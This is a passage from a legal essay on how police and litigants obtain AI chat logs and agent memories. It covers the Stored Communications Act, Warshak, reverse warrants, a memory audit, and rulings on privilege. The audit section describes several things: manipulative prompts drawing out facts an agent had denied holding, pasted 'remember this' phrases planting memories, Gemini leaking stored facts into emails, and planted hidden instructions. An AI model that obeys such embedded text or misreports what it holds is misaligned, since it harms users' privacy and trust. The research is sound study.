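The argument from website visits is persuasive, and it would be odd to protect a question typed into Google but not the same question typed into ChatGPT. Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* also thought many chatbots fit both definitions of a service, but warned that a court might disagree because of the Act's outdated wording.

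Agents produce some data that is harder to classify as content or records. When Nora's agent searches her Gmail for the clinic's name, the search term looks like content and the time of the search looks like a record. A memory entry is easier to classify, because section 2703 expressly mentions material that a remote computing service creates by processing a customer's communications. The classifier's score is the hardest. It looks like a business record because OpenAI generates it for its own purposes, but a high score for self-harm or weapons reveals what the conversation was about.

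### Providers that train on chats or review them

Even if ChatGPT is a remote computing service, the Act's rules for content held by such a service may not cover many AI companies. The rules apply only if the provider holds the material "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" to the customer and is not authorized to access the contents "for purposes of providing any services other than storage or computer processing."

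Suppose Nora has a personal account and has left on the setting that lets OpenAI use her chats to improve its models. The government could argue that training a model for millions of other customers does not count as storing or processing Nora's data on her behalf. William Jeremy Robison made a similar argument about free cloud services in *Free at What Cost?* (2010), warning that providers could put customers' files outside the Act by using them to target advertising.

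Misuse monitoring is easier to defend than training. A company that checks prompts for malware or weapons plans protects the processing service it sells, much as an email company does by filtering spam, and a court could reasonably treat the checks as part of that service. Training mainly serves the company and its future customers. If courts adopted this distinction, Nora could improve her legal position by turning off the setting that allows training, and an employee whose company's contract forbids training would be better protected than someone using the same model at home.

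OpenAI could also rely on being an electronic communication service, which does not have to meet this condition. But the 180-day warrant rule covers only content in "electronic storage," which the Act defines as temporary storage on the way to delivery, or storage for backup. Nora's chat history is neither of these in any ordinary sense, because it is the main copy and she returns to it. A court that read the definitions literally could therefore decide that section 2703 does not protect the contents of her chats.

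A California appeals court did something close to this in July 2024, in a case about messages on Snapchat and Meta's services. It reasoned that the Act did not cover the messages because the companies had given themselves the right to use customers' content for their own business. Pell and Salgado (2024) wrote in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* that the decision upset a decades-old understanding. The California Supreme Court agreed to review the decision. If other courts adopted the same reasoning, it would apply at least as well to a chatbot company that trains on conversations.

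Without the Act's protection, the police could try to get chats with an ordinary subpoena, and the provider would be freer to hand them over voluntarily. Pell and Salgado want Congress to fix this by requiring a warrant for all content, whatever its age, and adding a modern definition of "processing services." They would also let defendants exclude evidence obtained in violation of certain parts of the Act, which defendants can't do now.

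### Warshak and the provider that monitors messages

If the statute does not protect Nora, she would have to rely on the Fourth Amendment. Her best precedent is the Sixth Circuit's *USA v. Harriet Warshak* (2010), which is about email. While investigating Steven Warshak, whose company sold herbal supplements, the government used a subpoena and then a court order under the Stored Communications Act to get about 27,000 of his emails from his internet provider, NuVox. It had not shown probable cause, and Warshak did not find out for about a year.

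The court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails held by a commercial provider and that the government needs a warrant to get them. It compared the provider to a post office or telephone company, which carries private messages without making them public. It also held the Act unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed the government to get such emails without a warrant. Warshak still failed to keep the emails out of his trial because the agents had relied on the Act in good faith.

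NuVox had reserved a right to access customers' emails in some circumstances, and the government argued that this ended Warshak's privacy. The judges disagreed. ZwillGen's *Sixth Circuit Holds That Email Is Protected by the Fourth Amendment* recounts that they compared him to a hotel guest, who keeps a right to privacy even though the staff can come in to clean. But they said an expectation of privacy might be unreasonable if a provider stated that it intended to "audit, inspect, and monitor" its customers' emails.

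AI companies come much closer to that description than NuVox did. OpenAI tells users that it monitors content to prevent misuse. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June and says it uses detection and monitoring to enforce its rules. A prosecutor could argue that either company is the kind of provider the Sixth Circuit had in mind.

There are good reasons to read the reservation narrowly. The judges said only that such a policy "might" be enough, and they took the phrase from a case about a government agency that monitored its own employees' internet use. An employer that owns the computers and sets rules for its staff has a different relationship with them than OpenAI has with Nora. A broad reading would also penalize users whenever a provider improved its safety checks, and it is hard to reconcile with *Chatrie*, where Google's own use of the data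 did not defeat the user's claim. Even so, the reservation gives prosecutors an argument they would not have if the provider never looked at chats.

*ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Eduardo Suarez and Sara Mieczkowski, 2026) advises defense lawyers to rely on *Warshak* and *Chatrie* together, since *Warshak* protects written content and *Chatrie* weakens the claim that users gave up that protection. But *Warshak* is a Sixth Circuit ruling, which binds federal courts in only four states. The Perkins Coie panelists thought a court might find less privacy where a user relies on several layers of agents or on outside plug-ins, because more companies can see the data.

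In practice, much of a user's protection depends on company policy. OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives American police a user's content, but accepts a subpoena for other information. It promises to tell the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. The policy of xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is vaguer, requiring "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant." EFF has said that Anthropic could also be more precise. Such policies give users less security than a court ruling would, because companies can change them at any time.

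### Reverse warrants for prompts

The Maine warrant was a reverse warrant: police started with prompts and used it to ask OpenAI who had written them. Police have used the same method on Google searches for years. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains that Google's employees turn the warrant into a text query and run it against billions of daily search records. As with geofence warrants, the police first see anonymized results and then get the identities of the users who interest them, sometimes with a second warrant. The results can include longer phrases, so a warrant for searches containing "123 Main Street" might also identify someone who typed "condos at 123 Main Street."

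Two courts have reached very different conclusions about whether a warrant can authorize a search through everyone's records. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), police investigating a fatal house fire in Colorado asked Google who had looked up the address in the previous two weeks, and Google found five IP addresses. The defendant argued that the warrant was too broad because it covered Google's entire database. Colorado's Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that the specific search terms acted as a filter and greatly reduced the intrusion on other users.

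The Fifth Circuit took the opposite view in *United States v. Smith* (2024), a case about the robbery of a postal worker. The police had used a geofence warrant covering one hour. The court accepted that the results might be narrow enough but objected to the search that produced them, because Google had to look through 592 million accounts for officers who had "no idea who they are looking for." The court considered this a general warrant, the kind of open-ended search authority that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent, but it admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception.

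Under the reasoning in *Seymour*, the Maine warrant looks easy to defend. *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement* (Pfefferkorn's slides, 2026) notes that the affidavit devotes five pages to ChatGPT's lengthy answers, so a match with more than one account was very unlikely. The agents also had good evidence against whoever had written the prompts, because the suspect had described the prompts in the same conversations that linked him to the forums. *Smith* is a more serious obstacle, because OpenAI may have had to search a great many users' chats to find the right user, and a court that objected to the search itself would not care that it produced only one name. The government could answer that its agents, unlike the officers in *Smith*, were looking for a particular person and only lacked his name.

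A demand for everyone who had asked about a subject would be far more intrusive. Pfefferkorn gives the example of a search for a street address, which might identify an arsonist but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza. If the police asked for every chatbot user who had discussed a certain poison, the list could include novelists, worried parents and nurses, and the police would have no particular reason to suspect most of them. The Colorado court held that a warrant for search history needs especially close scrutiny because searching involves free expression. Suarez and Mieczkowski therefore think that users might challenge demands for their chats under the First Amendment as much as the Fourth.

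Such a demand would be technically harder than a keyword search, because people can ask the same question in thousands of ways. But misuse monitoring could make it easier. If a provider already uses classifiers to label chats about poisons or explosives, the police could ask for a list of the flagged accounts. They would then be finding suspects with labels designed to help a small safety team decide which chats to review, and the list would include users the classifier had flagged by mistake.

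Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, argues in *Limiting Reverse Searches in the Stored Communications Act* (2026) that the Act probably does not authorize reverse searches. Section 2703 gives him some support because it refers to records pertaining to "a subscriber to or customer of" a service, which suggests that the police already have someone in mind. The government could reply that statutes often use the singular to cover the plural. Ohm would ban reverse searches by default and initially allow only geofence warrants. Even for those, the police would have to show that they were investigating a serious crime and needed the search, and the law would cap the number of people they could identify.

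His proposal would bar the Maine warrant as well as broader ones. That seems a serious drawback when the agents could describe one suspect so precisely, but an exception for "specific" prompts would leave judges to decide how specific a prompt must be. Utah has passed a law restricting keyword warrants, and other states have considered similar bills.

For now, much depends on how hard companies resist. OpenAI's policy says a request must "unambiguously identify" the accounts sought, and a demand to identify everyone who had asked about a poison would seem to fail that test. Google's experience suggests the pressure can grow quickly. By 2021, geofence warrants made up more than a quarter of the warrants it received in the United States. Apple, which did not have a comparable database, reported receiving only 36 geofence warrants in 2022.

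### How police get chats in practice

Police can often read a suspect's conversations without going to the AI company. If they have the suspect's unlocked phone, they can open the app and read them there, as officers did in the vandalism case involving smashed windshields. The provider's policy on warrants is then irrelevant, as is any privacy the user might have against the provider.

Chats can be useful to prosecutors because they may show what a person was thinking. After the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, the government charged a man with arson and alleged in the charging documents that he had asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if a fire starts because of their cigarettes. The question might suggest guilt, an attempt to prepare an excuse, or ordinary worry after an accident. A log preserves the exact words, but a jury would still have to decide what he meant.

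In a stalking case, FBI agents searched a suspect's home and seized his devices, and he admitted using AI. The browser history on his Chromebook led them to Grok, so they got a warrant for xAI's records. According to Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*, xAI provided prompts that had generated about 200 pornographic videos of a woman resembling the wife of the man the suspect was accused of harassing. This was an ordinary warrant for a known person's account, although it remains sealed and its legal authority is not public.

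Requests to providers are still rare for services of this size, but they are growing fast. OpenAI's report for late 2024, its report for late 2025 and its *Trust & transparency* page give these figures:

| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |
| Total | 71 | 309 | 794 |

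The total rose about elevenfold in eighteen months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests, affecting 84 accounts, and to 1 of 10 emergency requests. Anthropic received far fewer requests in the same period. It provided data for both of its content requests and for 7 of its 20 non-content requests.

These reports do not show how many demands were reverse warrants, a figure EFF has asked AI companies to publish separately. They also count requests rather than people, and one reverse warrant could expose many users.

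Online providers' own monitoring gives the police far more leads on child sexual abuse material than warrants do. When providers discover apparent material of this kind, US law requires them to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports on to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, more than 800 for every government request for content.

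### National security and foreign requests

Intelligence agencies have other ways to get the same records. The FBI can send a company a national security letter, which demands limited information about a user's identity without a judge's approval. Under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government can also collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. This data includes many messages from Americans who communicate with them, and the FBI has searched for those messages without a warrant. A federal judge in New York ruled such searches unconstitutional in 2024.

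Shanzay Pervaiz (2026) points out that the definitions in the Stored Communications Act shape the reach of section 702 as well as ordinary police requests. A ruling that ChatGPT is an electronic communication service or a remote computing service would therefore help Nora against the local police, but would also make it harder for OpenAI to argue that section 702 doesn't apply to the company.

In mid-April 2026, section 702 was about a week from expiring and the House was considering an 18-month extension. The surveillance court had already renewed its approval of the program, so collection could continue until March 2027 even if Congress let the law lapse. Members of both parties had introduced a bill that would require a warrant to search for Americans' messages, but it had made no progress.

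Foreign police usually have to ask the US Justice Department to take their request for content to an American judge, who applies American standards such as probable cause. Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that let their authorities send demands directly to the company.

The public can learn very little about the national security requests because companies may report them only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249. Anthropic, which publishes its figures after a one-year delay, reported 0 to 99 for 2024.

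## An audit of what five AI agents remember

A legal demand for someone's ChatGPT account could cover the agent's memory as well as the chats. Nora can reread her chats, but she may not know what is in the memory, which makes it harder to say whether the memory belongs to her or to OpenAI.

### How agent memory works

An agent can carry information from one session to the next in several ways. If Nora types "remember that I prefer morning trains," the system saves a short entry. It can also save one without being asked, as it did after her clinic trip. Many agents can also draw on past chats, so a fact can resurface even if no entry contains it. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) distinguishes between visible memory, which users can inspect, and internal memory, which may be hidden from them.

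ChatGPT's memory has become harder to inspect. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the saved memories of 2024 were notes ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember." In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws on many past chats to build a general picture of the user. The version it released in June 2026 also updates that picture as time passes. For example, if the memory includes a user's plan to go to Singapore in July, the system changes it after the trip to record that the user went.

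Users now review this material mainly through a summary. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) explains that, by September 2026, they could see specific entries only by switching back to the older system. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes a separate feature that shows the information behind a personalized answer and lets the user edit or delete it. This feature helps only after ChatGPT has used the information.

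Automatic updates also make incidents harder to investigate. If Nora's agent did something harmful in October because of a memory, an investigator in December might find that the system had since rewritten that memory. The investigator would need the October version, but Nora might well prefer that OpenAI not keep old copies.

### The FORGETMENOT audit

Outsiders can't look inside a provider's servers, so Jarin and her colleagues gave the agents invented facts and then tried to retrieve those facts. In June and July 2026, they ran about 3,800 sessions on free accounts with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot.

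The researchers created two fictional people and gave each of them 83 personal attributes, including a Social Security number, medical conditions, income and events such as a divorce. They chose rare values and unusual combinations, so an agent that gave the right answer was probably recalling it rather than guessing. A lucky guess is harder to rule out for attributes with few possible values, such as relationship status.

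In the ordinary chats, the fictional users revealed these facts while asking for help with everyday tasks, such as writing an email or planning expenses, and never asked the agent to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chats but left the saved memory in place. To see what remained, they read the memory page where there was one, asked the agent what it remembered about the user, and asked about each fact separately. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 99 percent of a 500-answer sample.

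The number of facts they found, out of 83, depended heavily on where they looked:

| Agent | On the memory page | In answers to questions about each fact | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 59 | 26 |
| Gemini | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Copilot | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| Claude | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Replika | 32 | 40 | 8 |

On average, the agents could repeat 21.2 percentage points more of the 83 facts than their memory pages showed. The pages showed only about half of what the agents could repeat. Claude did best, but its page still left out five of the 26 facts that the researchers found in its memory across all three methods.

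Users can't reliably find out what an agent remembers by asking it. When Jarin and colleagues asked ChatGPT what it remembered, it gave 26 facts, fewer than half as many as when they asked about each fact separately. Copilot once answered that it had no birth date when they asked for it directly, then gave the date in response to a manipulative prompt. The researchers tried several types of manipulative prompt, including false claims of urgency and tasks that required the missing fact, and some facts came out in response to only one type.

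The audit is good evidence that the memory pages are incomplete, but weaker evidence of what the companies store. The researchers inferred hidden memory from the agents' answers, but a correct answer might come from a hidden profile or from a copy of a chat that the company had not finished deleting. OpenAI was also preparing to move free accounts to its new memory system around the time of the audit, so the ChatGPT results may mix two systems.

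### Deletion, pasted text and Gemini's emails

The researchers also deleted both the chats and the saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked about the facts again. ChatGPT still correctly answered 26.7 percent of direct questions about facts from ordinary chats. The rate was 23.8 percent for Copilot, 13.4 percent for Replika, 0.6 percent for Claude and zero for Gemini. ChatGPT's answers included a user's ulcerative colitis and estrangement from their parents. Gemini's option to delete memories was unavailable during the test, so the researchers could delete only its chats.

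The results show that some copy was still available to the agent two days after the user had done everything the settings allowed. If the police served a warrant that week, they might obtain information that the user believed was gone. The results don't prove that any company keeps the data permanently, because two days is a short wait. OpenAI gives itself up to 30 days to remove a deleted chat, and its *Memory FAQ* warns that deletions can take time to spread through its systems.

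The exact percentages are less reliable. In a second set of sessions, where the fictional users pasted in text, Copilot's rate after deletion fell from 23.8 to 1.9 percent. Jarin and her colleagues do not explain the drop, and with only two fictional users, it is hard to tell whether it is real.

Those sessions tested whether an agent might mistake a phrase in a document for an instruction from the user. The user pasted text containing personal facts and phrases such as "remember this," then asked in the next message for something else, such as a summary. The share of facts in memory rose from 39.8 to 65.1 percent for Copilot and from 31.3 to 47 percent for Claude. Claude stored no identifiers, such as phone numbers or legal names, after the ordinary chats, but stored half of them after the pasted text. The average gap between the memory pages and the agents' answers also grew, to 25.5 percentage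 points.

The phrases may not explain the whole increase, because the pasted text also put many facts into a single message, while the ordinary chats spread them over ten or more turns. A fairer test would have used the same pasted text without the phrases. The result still matters for Nora, whose agent reads hundreds of emails. If her sister writes "remember, Mom doesn't know yet," the agent might save something neither of them wanted it to keep. An attacker could also use this weakness to plant a false memory, and OpenAI might not discover it unless its misuse monitoring covered the memory entries.

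Stored facts can also leave the provider's systems. The researchers tested whether Gemini would put remembered information into an email to someone else. They counted a leak only if the fact appeared in the email but nowhere in the current session. Gemini disclosed the tested fact in 31.9 percent of cases, and 59 of the 83 facts leaked at least once, including a home address, an immigration status and emergency treatment after a miscarriage. Identifiers such as Social Security numbers leaked much less often.

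For this demonstration, the researchers had filled Gemini's memory with sensitive facts and used prompts that could draw them out, so the result does not mean that a third of its everyday emails reveal secrets. They tested only Gemini because the other agents did not send emails on their own in the experiments. A leak of this kind would still undo much of the protection a warrant gives the user, because the police could ask the recipient for the email instead.

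### Health information in ChatGPT's memory

Jarin and her colleagues used invented people, so their audit can't show what real users' memories contain. Zaman and Hoque studied 179,057 real ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They used a language model to look for health information and found it in about a fifth of the conversations. They also examined 7,051 saved memories from 766 of these users.

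ChatGPT had written 95.36 percent of the memories without a direct request. Zaman and Hoque counted a memory as requested if the user's preceding message contained a word such as "remember" in one of several languages. This method would miss a request made earlier in the conversation, but that could hardly explain such a high figure. By leaving memory on, the users had agreed to the feature in general, but they had rarely chosen the individual entries.

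OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* states that the company trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. Zaman and Hoque found 256 entries that they rated as a high or extreme privacy risk, typically because the entries named a hospital, a patient number or a stigmatized condition. *Your Year with ChatGPT* also states that ChatGPT tells users when it saves a memory, but in Zaman and Hoque's own trials the notice did not always appear.

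Their estimate of how much health information the memories contain is less reliable. They report that 41 percent of entries included some, but they also gave 82 percent of entries the lowest risk score, which they reserved for text with no personal health data. The risk scores imply that about 18 percent of entries contained such data, and many of those included only mild details about age, diet or exercise.

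Zaman and Hoque rated 3.62 percent of conversations and 3.63 percent of memories as high risk, which doesn't support their claim that memory keeps a disproportionate amount of the most sensitive information. They are more persuasive on how memory changes the information. When a user asks about a cough this week, the agent can record that the user has a persistent cough, and that entry may outlast the illness.

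Memory is also much quicker to search than chats. The typical user in the study had 75 conversations, while users with saved memories had about nine entries each, which a detective could read in a minute. Saved memories could also undermine the time limit in a warrant. The Maine warrant covered records from April 2025, but a memory in use that month could contain something the user had said a year earlier. A judge who wants to limit a search to one month should therefore specify whether it includes memory and, if so, which entries.

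The study is also limited to the older saved memories, so it reveals little about the summaries that OpenAI now creates in the background. The participants had to know how to export their data, and may therefore differ from other users in those countries.

### The user's content, an inference or a business record

No court is publicly known to have applied *Chatrie* even to a prompt, so the legal status of agent memory has to be worked out by analogy. Suppose OpenAI holds three records from Nora's inbox session: the visible entry about the morning train; a hidden entry, "Seriously ill," which the system inferred from her sister's email; and the safety classifier's rating of the session for self-harm.

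| | Visible entry | Hidden entry | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How revealing is it? (*Carpenter*) | Shows a medical routine | States a conclusion about her health | Depends on whether it names a subject |
| Did she choose to share it? (*Carpenter*) | She left memory on and can read the entry | She doesn't know it exists | She never gave it to OpenAI |
| Which of Gorsuch's property rights does she have? | She can view, edit and delete it | Almost none in practice | None |
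| Is it content under the Stored Communications Act? | Probably | Probably, if OpenAI holds it to serve her | Probably not, unless it reveals what she wrote |
| Closest description | Her own content | An inference about her | OpenAI's business record |

The visible entry has the best claim to protection because it closely resembles Location History. The Supreme Court majority protected Location History partly because users consulted it and could edit it. Nora can also consult and edit the entry about the train. It should not matter that she didn't write it, since Google's software wrote the location records too.

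The majority's reasoning probably covers the hidden entry, which reveals more about Nora than the visible one does. The hidden entry is harder to classify because she can't consult it, which makes it less like a personal journal. But Timothy Carpenter didn't consult his carrier's location records either, and the Court still protected them. It is also difficult to argue that Nora voluntarily shared a conclusion she has never seen.

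Gorsuch's approach, by contrast, weighs against Nora. She can't view, edit or delete an entry she can't find, so she lacks most of the rights that supported Chatrie's property claim. Gorsuch said a person doesn't need complete ownership, just as a tenant has Fourth Amendment rights in a rented home, and Nora could also rely on OpenAI's promises to protect her data. Even so, OpenAI could weaken her property claim by removing the entry from her memory page, and it would be perverse if hiding information from users made it easier for the police to get.

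Jarin and colleagues recommend that regulators require providers to disclose all the information about a user that can influence an agent's later behavior. They propose this to support privacy and control, but it could also give users a stronger property claim. European access and deletion rights might have a similar effect.

Alito would probably say that none of these records belongs to Nora. An agent that books trains is very close to a travel agency he imagined, which helps a customer plan trips and, under its contract, keeps a detailed history of them for its own business. In his view, the customer would traditionally have had no right to object if a grand jury subpoenaed that history.

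Alito's distinction between a person's files and the facts a company compiles from them would also count against Nora. He reasoned that if Chatrie had written a private memoir about his crimes, the police could still have asked its proofreader whether Chatrie was at the credit union. A memory entry is a company's summary of facts, so even if Nora's chats are her papers, OpenAI's note that she takes the morning train to a clinic might not be.

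The majority did not answer this point directly, but it held that a search had occurred even though Google had given the police only a spreadsheet of facts. That was the better result, especially as applied to AI companies, which can summarize a user's entire history in seconds. If the Fourth Amendment didn't cover summaries, the police could ask OpenAI for a list of every illness Nora had mentioned without requesting the chats.

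Alito's argument is stronger for the safety score, which resembles a bank's internal fraud rating more than a customer's letter. But carriers also used cell-site records for their own purposes, and the Court still protected them, so the score could be protected even if it is a business record. Requiring a warrant for any score that reveals the subject of a conversation would be sensible. OpenAI could still calculate the scores and act on them.

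The Stored Communications Act offers less certain protection for memories. OpenAI says it may use saved memories to improve its models if the user leaves that setting on, so the government could challenge the memories' protection under the Act, as it could for chats used in training.

The log of the agent's tool calls combines content, such as search terms and retrieved emails, with records, such as times and error codes. A court that classified the whole log as a business record would expose the emails inside it. If the court classified it all as content, investigators would need a warrant just to learn when the agent had contacted Gmail.

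Nora's agent wrote the search, not Nora. If courts follow the cases on web browsing, that is unlikely to remove her protection, because a browser also sends many requests that its user never sees. The Perkins Coie panelists' concern about layers of agents applies most directly to these logs.

### Other people's emails and files

Much of what an agent reads was written by people who never agreed to its terms. Neither study measured how much of that writing ends up in memory. Jarin and her colleagues gave the agents information only about the account holder. Zaman and Hoque told their language model to assume that any symptom was the user's own unless the user said otherwise, so they may have counted some illnesses of users' relatives as the users' own.

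If the police obtained Nora's session without a warrant and found evidence against her sister in the email, the sister could not rely on the violation of Nora's rights. In his *Chatrie* dissent, Alito cited *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978) for the rule that defendants can't assert other people's Fourth Amendment rights. He applied the rule to the church inside the geofence because Chatrie had not claimed an expectation of privacy there.

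The sister would have to show that the police had violated her own rights, and she would probably fail. Older cases hold that people take a risk when they confide in someone else, and she chose to write to Nora. She could answer that she shared the diagnosis with Nora and not with OpenAI, and that under *Chatrie* the question is whether a person wanted the company to see the information. But Nora was free to forward the email to anyone, and connecting her inbox to an agent is not very different.

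If the police charged Nora instead, she could object to the search of her account, including the emails other people had sent her. The same message could therefore be inadmissible against Nora but admissible against her sister. That gives the police a reason to look for a suspect's messages in the accounts of friends who use agents. Connecting one inbox to an agent can expose years of other people's correspondence, and OpenAI has no obvious reason to notify those people when it gives their messages to the police.

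If a colleague gives Nora's agent access to a spreadsheet they both edit, the colleague can still change or delete the original. Under Gorsuch's approach, that control could support the colleague's property claim to the original, even though Nora has access too. A claim to the copy in OpenAI's log would be weaker, because the colleague can't see or delete that copy.

OpenAI could reduce this exposure by deleting other people's messages soon after the agent reads them. But if an attacker sent Nora a message with hidden instructions and her agent followed them, that message would be an investigator's main evidence of what went wrong. OpenAI could keep only the messages that the agent acted on, although it may not be clear until much later which ones those were.

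## Heppner and Kim: whether a chat with an AI is confidential

Prosecutors cannot always use what agents seize under a valid warrant. If FBI agents search a defendant's home and take letters from his lawyer, attorney-client privilege can keep those letters out of the case. Privilege is separate from the Fourth Amendment's limits on how the government gets records, and it governs whether a court can force people to reveal them or let anyone use them as evidence.

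Attorney-client privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer that are meant to be confidential, are kept confidential and are made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that someone prepares for a lawsuit, such as notes on strategy, though an opponent can sometimes get it by showing a substantial need. According to Midpage's *AI on Trial in New York*, a client can lose attorney-client privilege by sharing the communication with almost any outsider, but loses work-product protection only if an opponent is likely to get the material. This difference matters for chatbots because every prompt goes to an outside company.

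| | Fourth Amendment | Attorney-client privilege | Work-product protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it restrain a private opponent in a lawsuit? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does a valid warrant overcome it? | Yes | No | No |
| What happens if the person gives the material to a company? | Unsettled for chats; protection survived in *Chatrie* | Protection may end | Protection usually survives |

### What Heppner typed into Claude

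Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on his defense strategy and the factual and legal arguments he might make. According to his lawyers, he typed in information he had learned from them and later shared the results with them. But they had not told him to use Claude.

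FBI agents found about 31 documents recording these exchanges among the papers and devices they seized from Heppner's home, so they did not need to ask Anthropic for them. His lawyers did not challenge the search warrant but claimed that the documents were privileged, and the prosecutors agreed not to read them until the court had decided. Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim in *United States v. Heppner*, which he believed was the first US ruling on the question.

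Rakoff's main reason for rejecting attorney-client privilege was that Claude is not a lawyer, which he said was enough on its own. Some commentators had argued that prompting an AI is like typing in an online word processor, not like talking to a third party. Rakoff replied that using a word processor is not privileged in itself either. He added that every recognized privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship," such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client. He took this argument from Ira Robbins's essay *Against an AI Privilege*.

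Rakoff also found that the chats were not confidential, relying on Anthropic's privacy policy. Under the policy, Anthropic collected users' prompts and Claude's answers, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. It could also disclose personal data in connection with a dispute or lawsuit, even without a subpoena. In his view, someone who had agreed to these terms could not reasonably expect confidentiality.

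Heppner's claim would have failed even under a stricter privacy policy, because Claude is not a lawyer. The policy could matter more for information from his lawyers, which may have been privileged before he typed it in. In a footnote, Rakoff held that Heppner had given up any such privilege by sharing the information with Claude and Anthropic, again citing the policy.

That footnote would cause serious problems for people who use agents. Suppose Nora is in a legal dispute with the clinic and her lawyer writes to her Gmail address. Google stores the messages, but people routinely email their lawyers this way without losing privilege. If Nora asks her agent to sort her inbox, it may read the lawyer's advice. On a broad reading of the footnote, she could then lose privilege over that advice. A court could avoid this result by treating the agent as another service that handles her mail, but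 Rakoff's reasoning makes that difficult.

Rakoff considered it a closer question whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. Rakoff thought this would have mattered if they had directed him to do it, because Claude might then have resembled an expert assisting the lawyers. Since Heppner had acted on his own, the issue was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself. Rakoff noted that when prosecutors asked Claude, it said it was not a lawyer and could not give formal legal advice. This is weak evidence of what Heppner wanted, because people often ask chatbots legal questions despite such disclaimers.

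Rakoff rejected the claim of work-product protection because, in his view, the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. Heppner's lawyers had not requested the documents, and they conceded that the documents had affected their strategy but did not reflect it when Heppner wrote them. Rakoff acknowledged that another judge in the same court had protected material a litigant prepared without a lawyer's direction, and said he disagreed.

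Heppner was convicted in May 2026 of securities fraud, wire fraud, and other charges. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that the privilege ruling left several questions open, including whether the result would change if the AI tool were not public, if its provider had a different privacy policy, or if a lawyer had told the client to use it.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie*, four months after Rakoff's ruling, weakened part of his reasoning. Rakoff had cited a recent order in a copyright case against OpenAI, which found that users lack substantial privacy interests in chats they "voluntarily disclosed" to the company. The majority in *Chatrie* rejected much the same argument about location records. The decision did not overrule Rakoff, because courts deliberately interpret privilege narrowly and the Fourth Amendment uses a different test.

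### Rulings that protected a litigant's chats

On February 10, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result on work product. Sohyon Warner was suing the company Gilbarco without a lawyer, and Gilbarco demanded all documents and information about her use of AI in the case. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Judge Anthony Patti (2026) denied the demand. He held that people who represent themselves can claim work-product protection and that Warner had not lost it by using ChatGPT. He wrote that AI programs "are tools, not persons," even if they have administrators in the background.

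Patti's ruling supports users less than that phrase suggests. He had already rejected most of Gilbarco's motion because the company filed it too late, so his comments on ChatGPT were an alternative reason for rejecting it. The legal news site Above the Law criticized him for ignoring the possibility that the provider kept the chats and trained on them.

A Colorado case, *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), dealt with that gap. Archie Morgan, who also had no lawyer, was suing his former employer, V2X, for discrimination. The company wanted to know which AI tool he was using and to restrict what he could upload to it. Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell accepted that popular AI companies collect users' data for training and other purposes, but held that this did not automatically end work-product protection. She drew on *Warshak* and *Carpenter*, while recognizing that the Fourth Amendment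 is a separate body of law. She thought the argument for privacy might be stronger for chatbots than for email, because companies design them to simulate empathy and encourage people to confide in them.

Dominguez Braswell gave two reasons for not following *Heppner*. First, hers was a civil case, and the federal civil rule protects material prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer. Second, Heppner had acted apart from his lawyers, whereas someone without a lawyer is both party and advocate. If Nora had a lawyer in her dispute with the clinic, only the first reason could help her. Rakoff might accept neither, since the earlier decision he rejected came from a civil case.

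The provider's terms still affected the outcome for Morgan. The judge ordered him to name any AI tool he had used with V2X's confidential documents. She also barred both sides from uploading such documents to an AI service unless its contract prohibited training on them, prohibited disclosure to outsiders except where essential to the service, and allowed deletion on request. She acknowledged that this would rule out most free or cheap AI tools and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage. Under her approach, ordinary terms do not expose a litigant's own thoughts to the other side, but they do make a chatbot unsuitable for someone else's confidential documents.

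Another case involved chats that a litigant tried to get directly from OpenAI. Alpha Tech Lending subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and answers from the chats of its opponent, Recchio, who was representing himself. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* reports that Recchio called the subpoena a "fishing expedition" and that the judge blocked it on work-product grounds on June 4.

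These rulings protect only chats used to prepare for a lawsuit, so they would not cover Nora's questions about her sister's illness or her plans to travel to the clinic.

### The warrant for Kim's ChatGPT records

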